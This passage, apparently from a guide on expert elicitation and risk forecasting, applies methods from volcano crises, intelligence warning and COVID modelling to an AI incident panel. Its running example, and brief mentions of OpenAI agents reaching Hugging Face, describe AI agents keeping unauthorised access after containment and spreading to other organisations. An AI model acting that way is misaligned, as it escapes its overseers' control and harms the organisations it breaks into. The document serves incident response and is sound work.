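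Trees also help locate disagreements. Suppose one member of the invented panel puts the chance of a disrupted service at 0.02 and another puts it at 0.10. The tree may show that they agree about the agents and differ only on the last branch, where one estimates 0.1 and the other 0.5. The facilitator can then end the debate about AI and consult someone who knows how hospitals cope when their computers fail.

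### When a branch is missing

The eruption of Pinatubo killed between 200 and 300 people, about 180 of them when roofs collapsed under ash that a typhoon had soaked with rain. The tree had no branch for roof collapse because it covered only hot ash flows. The scientists had put falling ash on their hazard map, but they treated it more as a nuisance than as something deadly. Their alert scheme also made no allowance for an eruption with little or no further warning. Hoblitt raised this objection on 2 June, and such an eruption occurred ten days later.

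Still, the scientists had concentrated on the right danger. They estimate that more than 20,000 of the people who fled would otherwise have died, so a warning that covered the worst danger and neglected a smaller one was far better than none. But no one can tell from the remaining numbers that a branch is missing.

The invented incident has a gap of this kind. Before first containment, the agents might have copied another organisation's passwords, which they could use to break into it even after losing access to the first company. The example assumes this can't happen, which keeps the arithmetic simple. If the agents had a 10% chance of spreading that way after losing access, the total chance of their reaching another organisation would be 0.20 + (0.5 × 0.1), or 0.25. The panel's total would be too low even though each of its three answers was right.

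One precaution is to add "some other way" at every split and have members assign it a probability, so that they at least have to consider it. Another is to search for branches systematically before any incident. Mengesha and colleagues choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This guards against planning only for what people already have in mind. Of the 15 scenarios the US government once used to plan for national emergencies, 12 involved terrorism.

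Newhall and Hoblitt warn that adding unnecessary branches can artificially lower the key probabilities. For example, a facilitator might split the invented panel's second question into three smaller steps. If members gave each step a reasonable-sounding chance of 0.6, the product would be 0.22, little more than half the original 0.4. To get 0.4, they would have to give each step about 0.74. Newhall and Hoblitt therefore keep only the branches needed to describe what might happen and to support decisions, though they always include rare disasters.

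Branches can also overlap. *Use of event trees in volcanic crises* (Wright, Ogburn and Pallister, 2018) points out that the early branches of a volcanic event tree exclude one another, but the later ones can happen together because one eruption may produce several dangers. Likewise, AI agents might disrupt both a hospital and a bank. Adding the two probabilities to get the chance of either disruption would double-count the case where both happen.

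The University of South Florida's *Bayesian Belief Networks* raises a more basic problem. An event tree should run forwards in time, from cause to effect, but volcanic trees often start with unrest and then branch on whether magma is rising, even though rising magma causes the unrest. Similarly, in an AI incident, an alert in the logs is a sign that agents may have access, so it shouldn't appear in the tree as a step towards their spreading. A panel should use the tree for the steps and keep a separate list of signs that would change the tree's probabilities.

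### Indicator lists

Intelligence officers have kept such lists since the early Cold War. Cynthia Grabo, an analyst at the US National Indications Center, devoted a chapter to them in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972), which was originally secret. In a shorter public version, Grabo (2002) distinguishes an indicator, a step the enemy might take, such as calling up reservists, from an indication, which is information that the enemy is taking that step.

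Analysts draw up the list in peacetime because in a crisis they have no time to study how the enemy's forces are organised, what their doctrine requires and what they did before earlier attacks. Grabo writes that the incoming material can easily grow tenfold, and that exhausted analysts may remember a relevant report but lack the energy to look it up. With a list written beforehand, they already know what to look for.

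An AI panel could make its own list by going through its tree in advance and asking what traces each step would leave in somebody's logs. Signs that the agents still had access might include the use of an account nobody at the company remembered creating. Signs of spread might include a second organisation reporting the same suspicious server name. The list also needs signs of improvement, such as a complete search by outside investigators that finds nothing.

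Grabo firmly opposed counting the indicators that have appeared and raising the alarm at, say, seven out of ten. She compared indications to testimony in a trial, which the jury still has to weigh. A few facts may convince people, while a great many may only make them suspicious, because they expect an enemy who is hiding something to be less obvious.

Counting indicators can mislead because some are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose an indicator appears in 90% of serious incidents and 60% of harmless ones. Seeing it multiplies the odds of a serious incident by 1.5, and four such indicators, if independent, multiply the odds by about five. A rarer indicator that appears in 30% of serious incidents and 1% of harmless ones multiplies the odds by 30 on its own, yet a simple count would rank the four weak indicators above it. The four would be even weaker evidence if they all came from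 the same faulty sensor.

A lack of new signs can also mislead. Grabo notes that there may be fewer new indications in the last days before a surprise attack than in the weeks before, because the preparations are finished. Analysts who report only what is new can then convince themselves that the danger is passing. Similarly, when Pinatubo suddenly gave off much less sulphur dioxide on 5 June 1991, scientists took the drop as an ominous sign and raised the alert, even though it meant one fewer high reading.

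Sometimes a sign means little until somebody compares it with another. In early 1962, American analysts working on the Soviet Union and Berlin noticed odd Soviet behaviour they couldn't explain, while a separate group followed Cuba. Grabo says the two groups worked largely independently almost until the discovery of Soviet missiles there, and that most of the research that might have connected their evidence came after the crisis. OpenAI's staff had much the same problem with the agents' message board.

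A nervous manager can't argue down a count as he might a judgment, so a count is a reasonable trigger for waking the panel or starting a new round. The panel then has to decide what the signs mean together and assign a probability to that interpretation. Grabo thought the attempt itself was worthwhile because it brings out facts and precedents that people would otherwise overlook.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

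A good warning can look wrong afterwards because people acted on it. Suppose the invented panel reports its 0.20 estimate, the developer shuts down all its agents that afternoon, and no other organisation suffers a break-in. Somebody will say that the panel exaggerated. The shutdown may have prevented further break-ins, or there may never have been any danger of them, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

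Volcanologists can check their forecasts more easily because an evacuation doesn't stop an eruption, so everyone can see afterwards whether the volcano erupted as feared. In 1976, the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated an area of over 70,000 people for three months, at a cost of several hundred million dollars, and the feared eruption never came. Sparks and Aspinall still think the cautious scientists understood the uncertainties better than their most prominent opponent, who had expected no major eruption.

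Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings succeed or fail by degrees, and that analysts should stop classifying them as either successes or failures. This is a fairer way to review a whole warning effort, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether 0.20 was the right number.

Asking the question twice helps, at least partly. In the invented incident, the facilitator would ask for the chance that the agents keep their access and reach another organisation within 72 hours, first if the developer leaves its other agents running, and then if it shuts them all down within six hours. The 0.20 is the answer to the first question. The gap between the two answers is the panel's estimate of how much a shutdown would reduce that chance, which is what the developer most needs to know.

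Newhall and Hoblitt do this for Juan. His risk of about one in a thousand assumes a warning system that works half the time. If he takes no precautions, the risk doubles to about one in 500. They call this the "Harry Truman" case, after a resident of Mount St. Helens. If he leaves before the eruption, his risk is close to zero.

The two questions need careful wording. A developer might shut down its agents only after discovering something awful, so members might sensibly give a *higher* probability of spread if a shutdown happened. To avoid this, the facilitator should ask what would happen if the developer shut the agents down now, knowing only what it knows now. The questions also need a strict definition of "shutdown". Otherwise, the developer might shut down half its agents, which meets neither condition, and the facilitator would have to throw out both answers.

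Even if the question is worded perfectly, only one of the two answers can be scored. If the developer shuts the agents down, nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise. A member who wants a shutdown can therefore exaggerate the danger of leaving the agents running, and if the warning leads to one, that forecast will never be checked. The scores that do exist will also be unrepresentative. Officials tend to act when a forecast is frightening, so the forecasts that assume no action will mostly be tested in incidents that looked mild.

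A laboratory could get around this by choosing at random whether to act, but nobody will do that with a hospital at risk. A panel can instead include some questions about facts that are already fixed but not yet established, such as whether the agents had copied another organisation's passwords before first containment, or whether the July break-in at Hugging Face and the loose agents at OpenAI were one incident or two. Responders can't change those answers afterwards, so the facilitator can score the panel's judgments whatever officials decide.

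## Collecting and combining the panel's judgments

A panel with well-worded questions can still fail if its members argue about the answers in the newspapers. Volcanologists argued in roughly this way during the 1976 crisis on Guadeloupe, where the feared eruption never came. The procedure volcanologists later adopted on Montserrat was a response to that dispute.

### The quarrel on Guadeloupe

La Soufrière volcano exploded unexpectedly on 8 July 1976, after a year of increasingly frequent earthquakes. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs who gave what advice. According to its *Timeline of the volcanic crisis from July 1975*, Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Paris institute that monitored the island, arrived within days. He said that no magma was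 involved and that a deadly flow of hot ash was extremely unlikely, but other scientists disagreed. On 26 July Tazieff reassured the prefect, the French government's chief official in Guadeloupe, and left for Ecuador.

On 10 August Tomblin, a visiting expert from Trinidad, told the prefect there was a 0.25 chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 0.5 chance of a large eruption, or about one in eight overall. Then analysts reported that 40% of the ash was fresh glass, a sign of new magma close to the surface. By 15 August Tomblin, the head of the local observatory and the head of the government's scientific committee all called the process irreversible, and the prefect ordered everyone out. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

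Tazieff came back on 29 August and contradicted the head of the scientific committee. An explosion injured him at the summit the next day, and the day after that he was still saying that people could safely return to work in the daytime. In September the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States found no fresh glass at all in ash from the July explosion. The report of fresh glass had been a mistake. Tazieff attacked his own institute over it, and the institute's scientific board dismissed him from his post. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation and recommended that people go home. (Many had already returned in stages, which is probably why accounts of the evacuation's length range from three months to six.)

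Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, describe a public debate between a few strongly opinionated experts, each offering a rival "truth". When they and other scientists reanalysed the evidence available on 31 August 1976, they got a probability of about 0.5 for no eruption and 0.4 for an eruption of magma. They knew the outcome, which may have affected their estimates. Still, neither figure is close to the prefect's 1 in 10,000 or Tazieff's reassurances. If somebody had collected the scientists' probabilities privately, officials could at least have seen how uncertain the whole group was.

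### The Montserrat procedure

In 1994 Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed using structured elicitation in volcanic crises, with a procedure developed for the European Space Agency. They soon had a chance to try it, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, an island of about 12,000 people, became active in July 1995 after 400 years. By September, according to *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006), the volcano's scientists were answering questions individually and a facilitator was combining their answers.

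More than 70 scientists and technical staff worked on the volcano over the next decade, and nearly all of them took part. In an ordinary hierarchy, the visiting scientists' views would probably have overridden those of the local technicians, some of whom were dealing with the eruption more directly. Keeping the answers semi-confidential also helped people who were reluctant to give their real opinion on a life-or-death question in front of colleagues, let alone politicians and reporters.

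In June 1997, a flow of hot ash killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone, and a series of violent explosions followed. That December, a risk assessment panel made the first comprehensive estimate of the danger to the island's population. The scientists debated each question before answering it individually. When their answers were far apart, they debated again, and sometimes found that someone had misunderstood the question. They didn't have to agree, and the facilitator kept the remaining differences in the result.

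*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that this panel updated its assessment whenever the volcano's behaviour changed significantly. In 2003 a scientific advisory committee appointed by the British government replaced the panel. The committee usually meets every six months and limits itself to 10 to 30 scenarios at a time because the work is tiring. It mostly judges how likely each scenario is over the next year. It once gave a 34% chance that lava would start flowing again within a year, with a range from 6% to 66%. Each assessment holds only until the next significant event.

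The committee has used the same method since 1997. If it had changed the method, the risk figure could have risen or fallen without any change in the volcano, and officials couldn't have told why. Its members have also mostly stayed out of the observatory's daily work, while relying on its data. An AI panel can't wait six months between meetings, but it could adopt both practices. It could hardly match the committee's experience with a single volcano, which probably helped the committee beat a simple baseline forecast.

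### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed the method used on Montserrat, which they call the classical model. It gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge their own uncertainty well. Each expert first answers a set of seed questions. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, chosen so that they think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

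Those three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If an expert is accurate, the true values for 20 seed questions should fall about once in the bottom interval, nine times in each of the middle two and once in the top.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. The facilitator works out the share of true values that fell in each interval, *s*₁ to *s*₄, and measures how far those shares are from the stated probabilities:

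I(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is then:

Cal = the probability that χ² ≥ 2*N* × I(*s*, *p*)

*N* is the number of seed questions, and χ² is a random variable that follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution approximates how 2*N* × I would vary through luck alone. Cal is therefore a p-value, the chance that an expert whose ranges were accurate would do at least this badly. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that bad luck alone would rarely produce such a poor result.

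An expert can be well calibrated but too vague to be useful, so the model also scores information:

Inf = the average of I(*f*, *g*) over the seed questions

For each question, *f* is the expert's probability distribution and *g* is a background distribution, usually a flat one over a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers. Narrow ranges score higher, whether or not they contain the truth. Finally, the expert's weight is:

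*w* = Cal × Inf if Cal is at least α, and 0 otherwise

The cut-off α gives the worst-calibrated experts no weight. Without it, experts might do better in the long run by giving ranges they didn't believe. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't set its value, so Cooke tries different values and keeps the one whose weighted combination of experts scores best on the seed questions. Some decent experts can end up with zero weight this way, because the others already cover what they know.

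A made-up example shows how heavily the weights penalize poor calibration. Experts A and B each answer 20 seed questions. For A, the true values fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the four intervals, so four lie outside A's 90% ranges. For B, they fall 4, 6, 6 and 4, so eight lie outside. A's calibration score is 0.62 and B's is 0.006. Even if B's ranges are narrow enough to earn three times A's information score, A gets about 35 times B's weight. The method is deliberately designed so that calibration counts for more than information. Aspinall notes that information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

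On Montserrat, the scientists' weights depended on their answers to seed questions written hastily in the first weeks of the crisis. The questions were meant to test reasoning about volcanic dangers more than scholarship. They covered, for example, the percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide caused by flows of hot ash and the approximate cost of a well-known evacuation. At full strength, the weighting model gave the best scorer 48,000 times the weight of the worst.

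Few groups of colleagues would accept such a large gap. Analysts can shrink it by reducing the "power" of the calibration test, which means calculating the scores as if people had answered fewer questions. Cutting the power to a third brought the Montserrat ratio down to 27:1. In the example above, the same cut would reduce the ratio between A's and B's calibration scores from about 100:1 to less than 4:1. In a British study of dam safety, the organisers capped the highest weight at 100 times the lowest, and in a further analysis they ensured that at least six of the 11 experts kept some weight.

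These compromises are sensible, but they leave the weights less objective than they look in the formulas. Somebody has to decide how unequal the group will let the weights be, and that decision can change the answer.

### Whether the weights are worth it

There is a good case in principle for weighting experts' judgments. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that age, experience and the opinion of peers rarely identify the person who will outperform the group.

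Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used those 33 studies to compare performance weights with equal weights. Performance weights had the better combined score (calibration times information) in all but one study, but that comparison used the same seed questions to set and test the weights. Colson and Cooke then set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights still scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If there were no real difference, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000.

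However, most of the advantage came from narrower ranges. Performance weights gave roughly twice as much information as equal weights but were less statistically accurate, with a calibration score about three-quarters as high. That may suit an engineer who needs a usable figure, but an incident panel should be more wary, because an official who sees a narrow range may stop preparing for anything outside it.

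Other researchers have been less impressed with performance weights. Robert Clemen first raised the problem of testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. In a preliminary check of 14 studies, he found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng later found that the weights did worse on questions not used to set them. Cooke replies that many of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from the published ones, and that another team's code contained errors. Those criticisms look serious, but they come from the method's inventor, as does much of the evidence in its favour. Hemming and colleagues tried performance weights on thirteen forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that they can help but aren't guaranteed to.

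The choice between equal and performance weights can change the combined estimate a great deal. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) describes six experts who estimated deaths for Kuwait's reparations claim after the first Gulf War. Their best estimates ran from 13 to 2,874. Equal weights gave 82 deaths (range 18 to 400) and performance weights gave 35 (range 16 to 54), and nobody can say which was closer to the true number. A UN commission refused to accept this kind of evidence because it was "not actual data".

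The seed questions are also a problem for an AI panel because they test how well people put ranges around quantities, such as the cost of an evacuation, while an incident panel mostly needs the probability of a single event. Someone may be good at one and bad at the other. Hemming and colleagues note that researchers have scored people on single events but haven't developed those scores into a formal weighting scheme.

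A new panel should therefore start with equal weights. Its members should still answer seed questions in quiet periods, both for practice and so that the facilitator can build a record. A good question might be how many days passed between break-in and discovery in a set of published incident reports. At least two outsiders should check the wording. In a Canadian study of a virus, the organisers had to drop two of 17 seed questions because they turned out to be ambiguous.

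### Equal weights, Delphi and IDEA

Equal weighting settles how to combine the answers, but the facilitator also has to decide whether members should see one another's answers and whether they should talk to each other.

Experts in a Delphi study, such as the 2025 survey on AI risks, usually don't meet. In the method's early form, they gave only single best estimates. Aspinall considers this a critical weakness because a single estimate doesn't show how uncertain the expert is, though he accepts that the method is quick and easy. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modern variant. It follows the same steps as the panel's rounds, with private answers before and after a discussion. The facilitator usually gives the final answers equal weight.

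| Method | What members do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights alone | Answer once, privately | As long as it takes to answer |
| Delphi | Answer, see the group's answers and answer again | Usually weeks by email, since each round waits for the slowest reply |
| IDEA | Answer privately, discuss and answer again privately | Hours in a single meeting, longer by email |
| Classical model | Answer seed questions, then the real ones | From a few hours to a week for each expert |

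The classical model also takes a lot of work. Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Aspinall estimates that a typical study takes between one month and one year of a person's time, though a volcano crisis can force people to work faster.

IDEA suits an incident panel best. The private first answers stop a confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point, and the discussion lets members correct misreadings of the question and share what they know before they answer again. Murray and colleagues have used it to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The main danger is that members will move towards the most senior person's view during the discussion. The facilitator can check for this by keeping the answers from before and after the discussion and comparing them.

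IDEA also works for quantities, such as how many servers the agents will reach. Members give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their best estimate, then say how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Hemming and colleagues report that this makes people less overconfident than asking them for values at fixed percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th.

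### Five answers, one number

In the invented incident, the facilitator asks five members for the chance that the agents keep their access and get into another organisation's systems within 72 hours of first containment. After discussion, their private answers are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. There are three common ways to combine them:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the five answers and divide by five | 0.25 |
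| Median | Take the middle answer | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn each answer into odds, multiply them, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability | About 0.20 |

An official who would order a shutdown at 0.22 would act on the mean but not on the median, so the facilitator must choose the rule for combining the panel's answers before anyone answers.

The mean is right if one member has the correct picture and nobody knows which, because each of the five members then has an equal chance of being that person. It gives weight to a lone alarmed member, which is useful when the danger is severe, but it also lets a member shift the result by exaggerating. If the member at 0.60 says 0.95 instead, the mean rises to 0.32.

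The median is the right choice when the facilitator is worried about slips, misread questions or people trying to steer the result. A median of 0.20 stays the same whether the highest answer is 0.60 or 0.95. The drawback is that it would stay the same even if the member who gave the highest answer were the only one who had read the logs properly. The others therefore need to learn what that member knows during the discussion.

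The geometric mean of odds is the most convenient for a panel that updates often. Suppose all five members think a new piece of evidence is three times as likely if the agents are going to spread as if they aren't. Each member can triple their odds before the facilitator combines them, or the facilitator can triple the combined odds. Either way the result is 0.43. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the first order gives 0.44 and the second gives 0.50, so the result would depend on whether the panel updated before or after combining.

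This rule is sensitive to extreme answers, though. If the member at 0.05 had said 0.001, the combined figure would have fallen from 0.20 to 0.10, while the mean would barely have moved. A single answer of zero would make the combined figure zero, whatever the others thought. A panel that uses this rule should ban answers of 0 and 1 and ask members to explain any answer close to either.

Using odds is also important when taking the geometric mean. Colson and Cooke give the example of 0.01 and 0.99, whose ordinary geometric mean is about 0.10. On a yes-or-no question, the same calculation would also give about 0.10 for the event not happening, so the two probabilities would not add up to 1. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.50 for both.

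The panel in the invented incident uses the median, so it reports 0.20. For a small panel working under pressure, slips and exaggeration are a bigger risk than awkward updating, and anybody can check a median by eye. Equal influence matters too. If hasty seed questions had given the member at 0.60 a hundred times as much weight as each of the others, the weighted mean would have been 0.58, which is almost entirely one person's opinion.

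The 0.20 happens to match the figure from the panel's event tree, 0.5 × 0.4, but the two can differ. Suppose one member gives the two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.2. Multiplying the steps gives totals of 0.72 and 0.02, which average 0.37. If the facilitator averages each step first, both come to 0.5 and the total is only 0.25. Members who think the agents are good at hiding will probably also think they are good at spreading, so gaps like this may be common. The facilitator should have each member work through the whole tree, and combine only the totals.

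### When members share their evidence

None of these rules accounts for how much evidence the members share. Suppose two members both start from a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then sees evidence that triples the odds, and each reports 25%. If they saw the same log entry, 25% is the right answer for the pair. But if they saw two unrelated pieces of evidence, the odds should triple twice, to 9 to 9, which is 50%. Any average of their reports would still be 25%, which reflects only one of the two pieces.

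Some forecasters push a group's combined probability away from 50% because they assume that members know different things. An incident panel shouldn't do this by default, because its members have mostly read the same summary and have just spent an hour sharing what else they know. It is better to bring evidence that only some members have into the discussion, so that everyone can include it in their second answers.

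When panel members rely on the same evidence, their agreement also seems more significant than it is. On Guadeloupe, three senior scientists agreed in mid-August that the danger was serious. They had good reasons, including the earthquakes, but they had also all heard about the fresh glass. No rule for pooling their judgments would have caught that mistake. Members should therefore name the one or two facts that their answer depends on most. If four out of five name the same laboratory result, the facilitator should next ask a second laboratory to check it.

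### Who sits on the panel

Hemming and colleagues report that groups of five to 12 usually capture most of the benefit of combining judgments. An AI panel of about five would need people who understand AI agents, people who investigate break-ins and someone who knows the services at risk. Few people know more than one of these fields well. Murray and colleagues found experts in both AI and a particular danger so scarce that they tried using language models as estimators. It is probably easier to recruit good specialists and teach them to use probabilities than to find people who already have all of these skills.

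The panel should have at least twice as many trained members as it needs on a given day. In April 2021 a group of volcanologists met by video call to rehearse for an eruption on the French island of Réunion. Tadini, Harris and colleagues report in *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (2022) that 31 experts began and 28 finished. The other three left because of connection problems and real emergencies elsewhere. A serious AI incident would pull away far more people, since the best investigators would be busy with it.

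Half of the Réunion group were permanent university staff, and the others included doctoral students, observatory staff, civil protection officers and a retired journalist who had covered the volcano for more than 30 years. Five analysts ran the exercise and gave no estimates. The experts had no part in designing it, because someone who helps to write a question may have an answer in mind. An AI panel's facilitator writes the questions alone for the same reason.

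Staff of AI companies are the hardest case because they often know the most about how the agents behave, but they may own shares in the company, hope for promotion there or have built the system that failed. A rival's employees have a different conflict of interest, since a high risk estimate might help their employer. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave a panel with no experience inside a large AI developer.

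A reasonable rule is that employees of a company involved in the incident should present evidence and answer questions, but leave before the panel makes its judgments. Staff of other AI companies could stay if they declare their interests and make up less than half of the panel. Members who have campaigned publicly for or against AI companies should declare that too. No employer should see how its own staff answered.

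The facilitator can also recalculate the result without any member who has a conflict of interest. If the person who said 0.05 in the invented incident works for a rival developer, leaving that answer out raises the median from 0.20 to 0.25. Officials can then see that excluding the member makes a modest difference. If the result had risen from 0.20 to 0.50, they would have good reason to ask for another opinion.

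### A round in two hours

The Réunion rehearsal shows that people can answer at this speed. The experts spent 45 minutes on 16 seed questions and then worked through four stages of an imaginary eruption. At each stage they had 20 minutes to read a new bulletin and answer three questions. The whole session took about two hours. But the analysts then needed 18 hours to process the answers, and the open discussion came only after that. Processing would take up a quarter of a 72-hour horizon, which is too long for a panel working within that limit.

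Most of that delay is avoidable. If members answer the seed questions before any incident, and the facilitator takes a median instead of calculating weights, there is time for a discussion and a second answer. A round with up to four questions might go like this:

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | The facilitator presents the evidence and reads out the questions. Members ask about anything unclear |
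| 15–30 | Members answer privately and name the facts that matter most to their answers |
| 30–70 | The facilitator shows the answers without names. Members discuss the evidence, starting with the reasons behind the highest and lowest answers |
| 70–85 | Members answer again privately |
| 85–95 | The facilitator checks extreme answers for slips and takes the medians |
| 95–120 | The facilitator writes up the result, members check the wording, and it goes to the officials |

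The first 15 minutes are worth keeping even when everyone is in a hurry, because they can reveal that experts have misunderstood a question. On Réunion, about half the experts misinterpreted one of the practice questions and the analysts had to discard it, which did little harm because it was only practice. In a real incident, the panel might not discover a similar misunderstanding until officials had already acted on its estimate.

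If time runs short, the facilitator should drop questions before skipping the second private answer. It is more useful for members to judge one question, discuss it and judge it again than to guess quickly at four. If only three members can join, the panel should still issue a result and state next to it how many members answered.

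## How often to update

A panel's risk estimate starts to go out of date as soon as officials receive it. The panel can update it on a fixed schedule, say every 24 hours, but if it does only that, officials may be left with an outdated estimate when something important happens between updates. It can also update after each important event, though a panel that relies only on events may react to noise. Organisations with long experience of crises mostly use both methods.

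### A weekly number that was two weeks old

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a British committee of modellers called the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational (SPI-M-O) agreed an estimated range for the reproduction number, R, every week. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, so an epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

In *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, Manley, Park and colleagues describe the routine from 2021, when the committee worked with the UK Health Security Agency. Each team submitted its model's estimate, and the agency's staff combined them. The modellers then met to explain their results and discuss why they differed, and a review group of officials and academics approved the final range. The modellers left out a model only if it had a clear error or its behaviour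 made no epidemiological sense, and they needed at least three models to publish anything.

Maishman, Schaap and colleagues (2021) set out the statistical method for combining the estimates. It treats each model's estimate as a sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢ = μ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is the estimate from model *i*, and μ is the average the modellers want to estimate. *u*ᵢ is the amount by which model *i* differs from that average because of its structure and assumptions, and *e*ᵢ is the error from the model's own uncertainty. The published range was a 90% interval for μ, rounded outwards to one decimal place. All models had equal weight, because they represented uncertainty in different ways and a model with less uncertainty wasn't necessarily more accurate.

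An interval for the average of several models can hide disagreement between them. For 14 September 2021, the combined range for the epidemic's reproduction number was 0.91 to 1.07. Models that used hospital data gave 0.80 to 0.93, which meant the epidemic was shrinking. Models that used case counts gave 0.98 to 1.15, which meant it was probably growing.

The bigger problem for a panel is the delay. From March 2021, the modellers used each model's estimate for a day two weeks earlier, because some models couldn't produce anything more recent. The range they agreed on 21 April therefore described the epidemic on 6 April. Meeting every day would not have fixed this, because officials would still have received estimates that were two weeks old.

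The committee knew about the problem and warned its readers. In its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020), dated 29 July, SPI-M-O put R in England between 0.8 and 1.0. But models that used community test results, which respond sooner than deaths do, gave higher values, and a growing share of those tests were positive. The committee therefore wrote that it was not confident that R was below 1, even though its own range went no higher than 1. Four weeks later, SPI-M-O (2020) put R in England between 0.9 and 1.1. In another statement, since published by Britain's COVID-19 inquiry, SPI-M-O (2025) warned that its estimates could not yet fully reflect the past two to three weeks, including any effect of newly announced measures.

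An AI panel should copy those warnings. Next to each probability, it should give the times of the round and of the latest evidence, and say whether any newer, rougher evidence suggests a higher or lower figure. The August statement also showed the previous three estimates, so readers could see the trend. A quicker measure helps too. De Angelis and colleagues point out in *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* that the epidemic's growth rate, which modellers can read directly from the case counts, reacts sooner than R. In an AI incident, the equivalent might be the number of machines per hour on which the agents run a command.

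### Reacting to everything

Updating after events keeps officials from relying on a number that everyone knows is wrong. However, a panel that watches many indicators will meet very often. Suppose, with made-up figures, that it watches 20 independent indicators, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm on any given day. There will be at least one false alarm on about one day in three. Members who have just given up two hours for a round may also feel they ought to change their estimates.

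A panel that updates only after events can also miss trouble that builds slowly. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, no single sign persuaded staff to stop the test. Such a panel also won't update on a quiet day, although the lack of events should change some of its probabilities.

The volcano-monitoring team at GNS Science, a New Zealand research institute, uses a mixed rule. It estimates the chance of an eruption mainly to decide whether its own staff can safely work on a volcano. In November 2012, several of them were at a vent a few minutes before it erupted. Team members send their estimates by email, and one request in January 2016 set a deadline of 4:30 that afternoon. At least eight people must respond, including a geochemist, a geophysicist and a geologist.

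The team's estimates normally last 13 weeks during minor volcanic unrest, four weeks during moderate or heightened unrest, and one week during an eruption. The team normally makes a new estimate when the alert level changes, and any member can ask for one at any time.

In 2016 the team made ten estimates for Whakaari, an island volcano popular with tourists. Six replaced estimates that had expired or were about to, and four followed changes in the alert level. The estimate of 18 April was due to last until July, but Whakaari erupted on the night of 27 April, and the team made a new one the next day. Twice that year, when the alert fell to its lowest level of unrest, the team let the existing estimate run until it expired. That seems sensible, since news of lower risk can often wait for the next regular estimate.

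Other organisations have chosen very different rhythms:

| Organisation | Regular rhythm | What sets the rhythm | What brings an earlier update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic Meteorological Office, for its hazard maps around the town of Grindavík since 2023 | Each map has an end date, usually days or weeks ahead | How quickly magma is building up underground | An eruption or a sudden movement of magma |
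| World Health Organization (WHO) emergency committees | At least every three months during an international emergency | WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months | The Director-General calls a meeting |
| US Watch Committee during the Cold War | Every week | Its regular report to the agency chiefs | A crisis, when it could meet daily |
| Incident command, the system US emergency services use to run a response | An "operational period", usually 12 or 24 hours | How long crews can work and how quickly the plan goes out of date | A sudden change in the incident |

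WHO's experience in January 2020 shows why a divided panel should meet again soon. Its committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January, split over whether the outbreak was an international emergency, and agreed to reconvene within about ten days. Confirmed cases rose more than tenfold in the following week. The committee met again on 30 January and advised WHO to declare an international emergency.

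Incident command staff write the plan for the next operational period during the current one, so a probability that arrives just after the planning meeting may go unused for 12 hours. An AI panel should find out when officials make their decisions and finish its regular round an hour or two before then.

### Events that force a new round

In the invented incident, the panel holds a round every 24 hours. The facilitator also calls an extra round if:

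- another organisation reports a server name or login that investigators have linked to the agents;
- investigators find an account or program that the company missed at first containment;
- the company or the developer changes its plan, so that the assumptions in the questions no longer hold; or
- a fact that members named as important to their answers turns out to be wrong.

Updating the judgment when old evidence is corrected would have been useful on Guadeloupe, where scientists relied on a mistaken report of fresh glass in the ash. A facilitator can easily overlook such a correction because it doesn't feel like an event.

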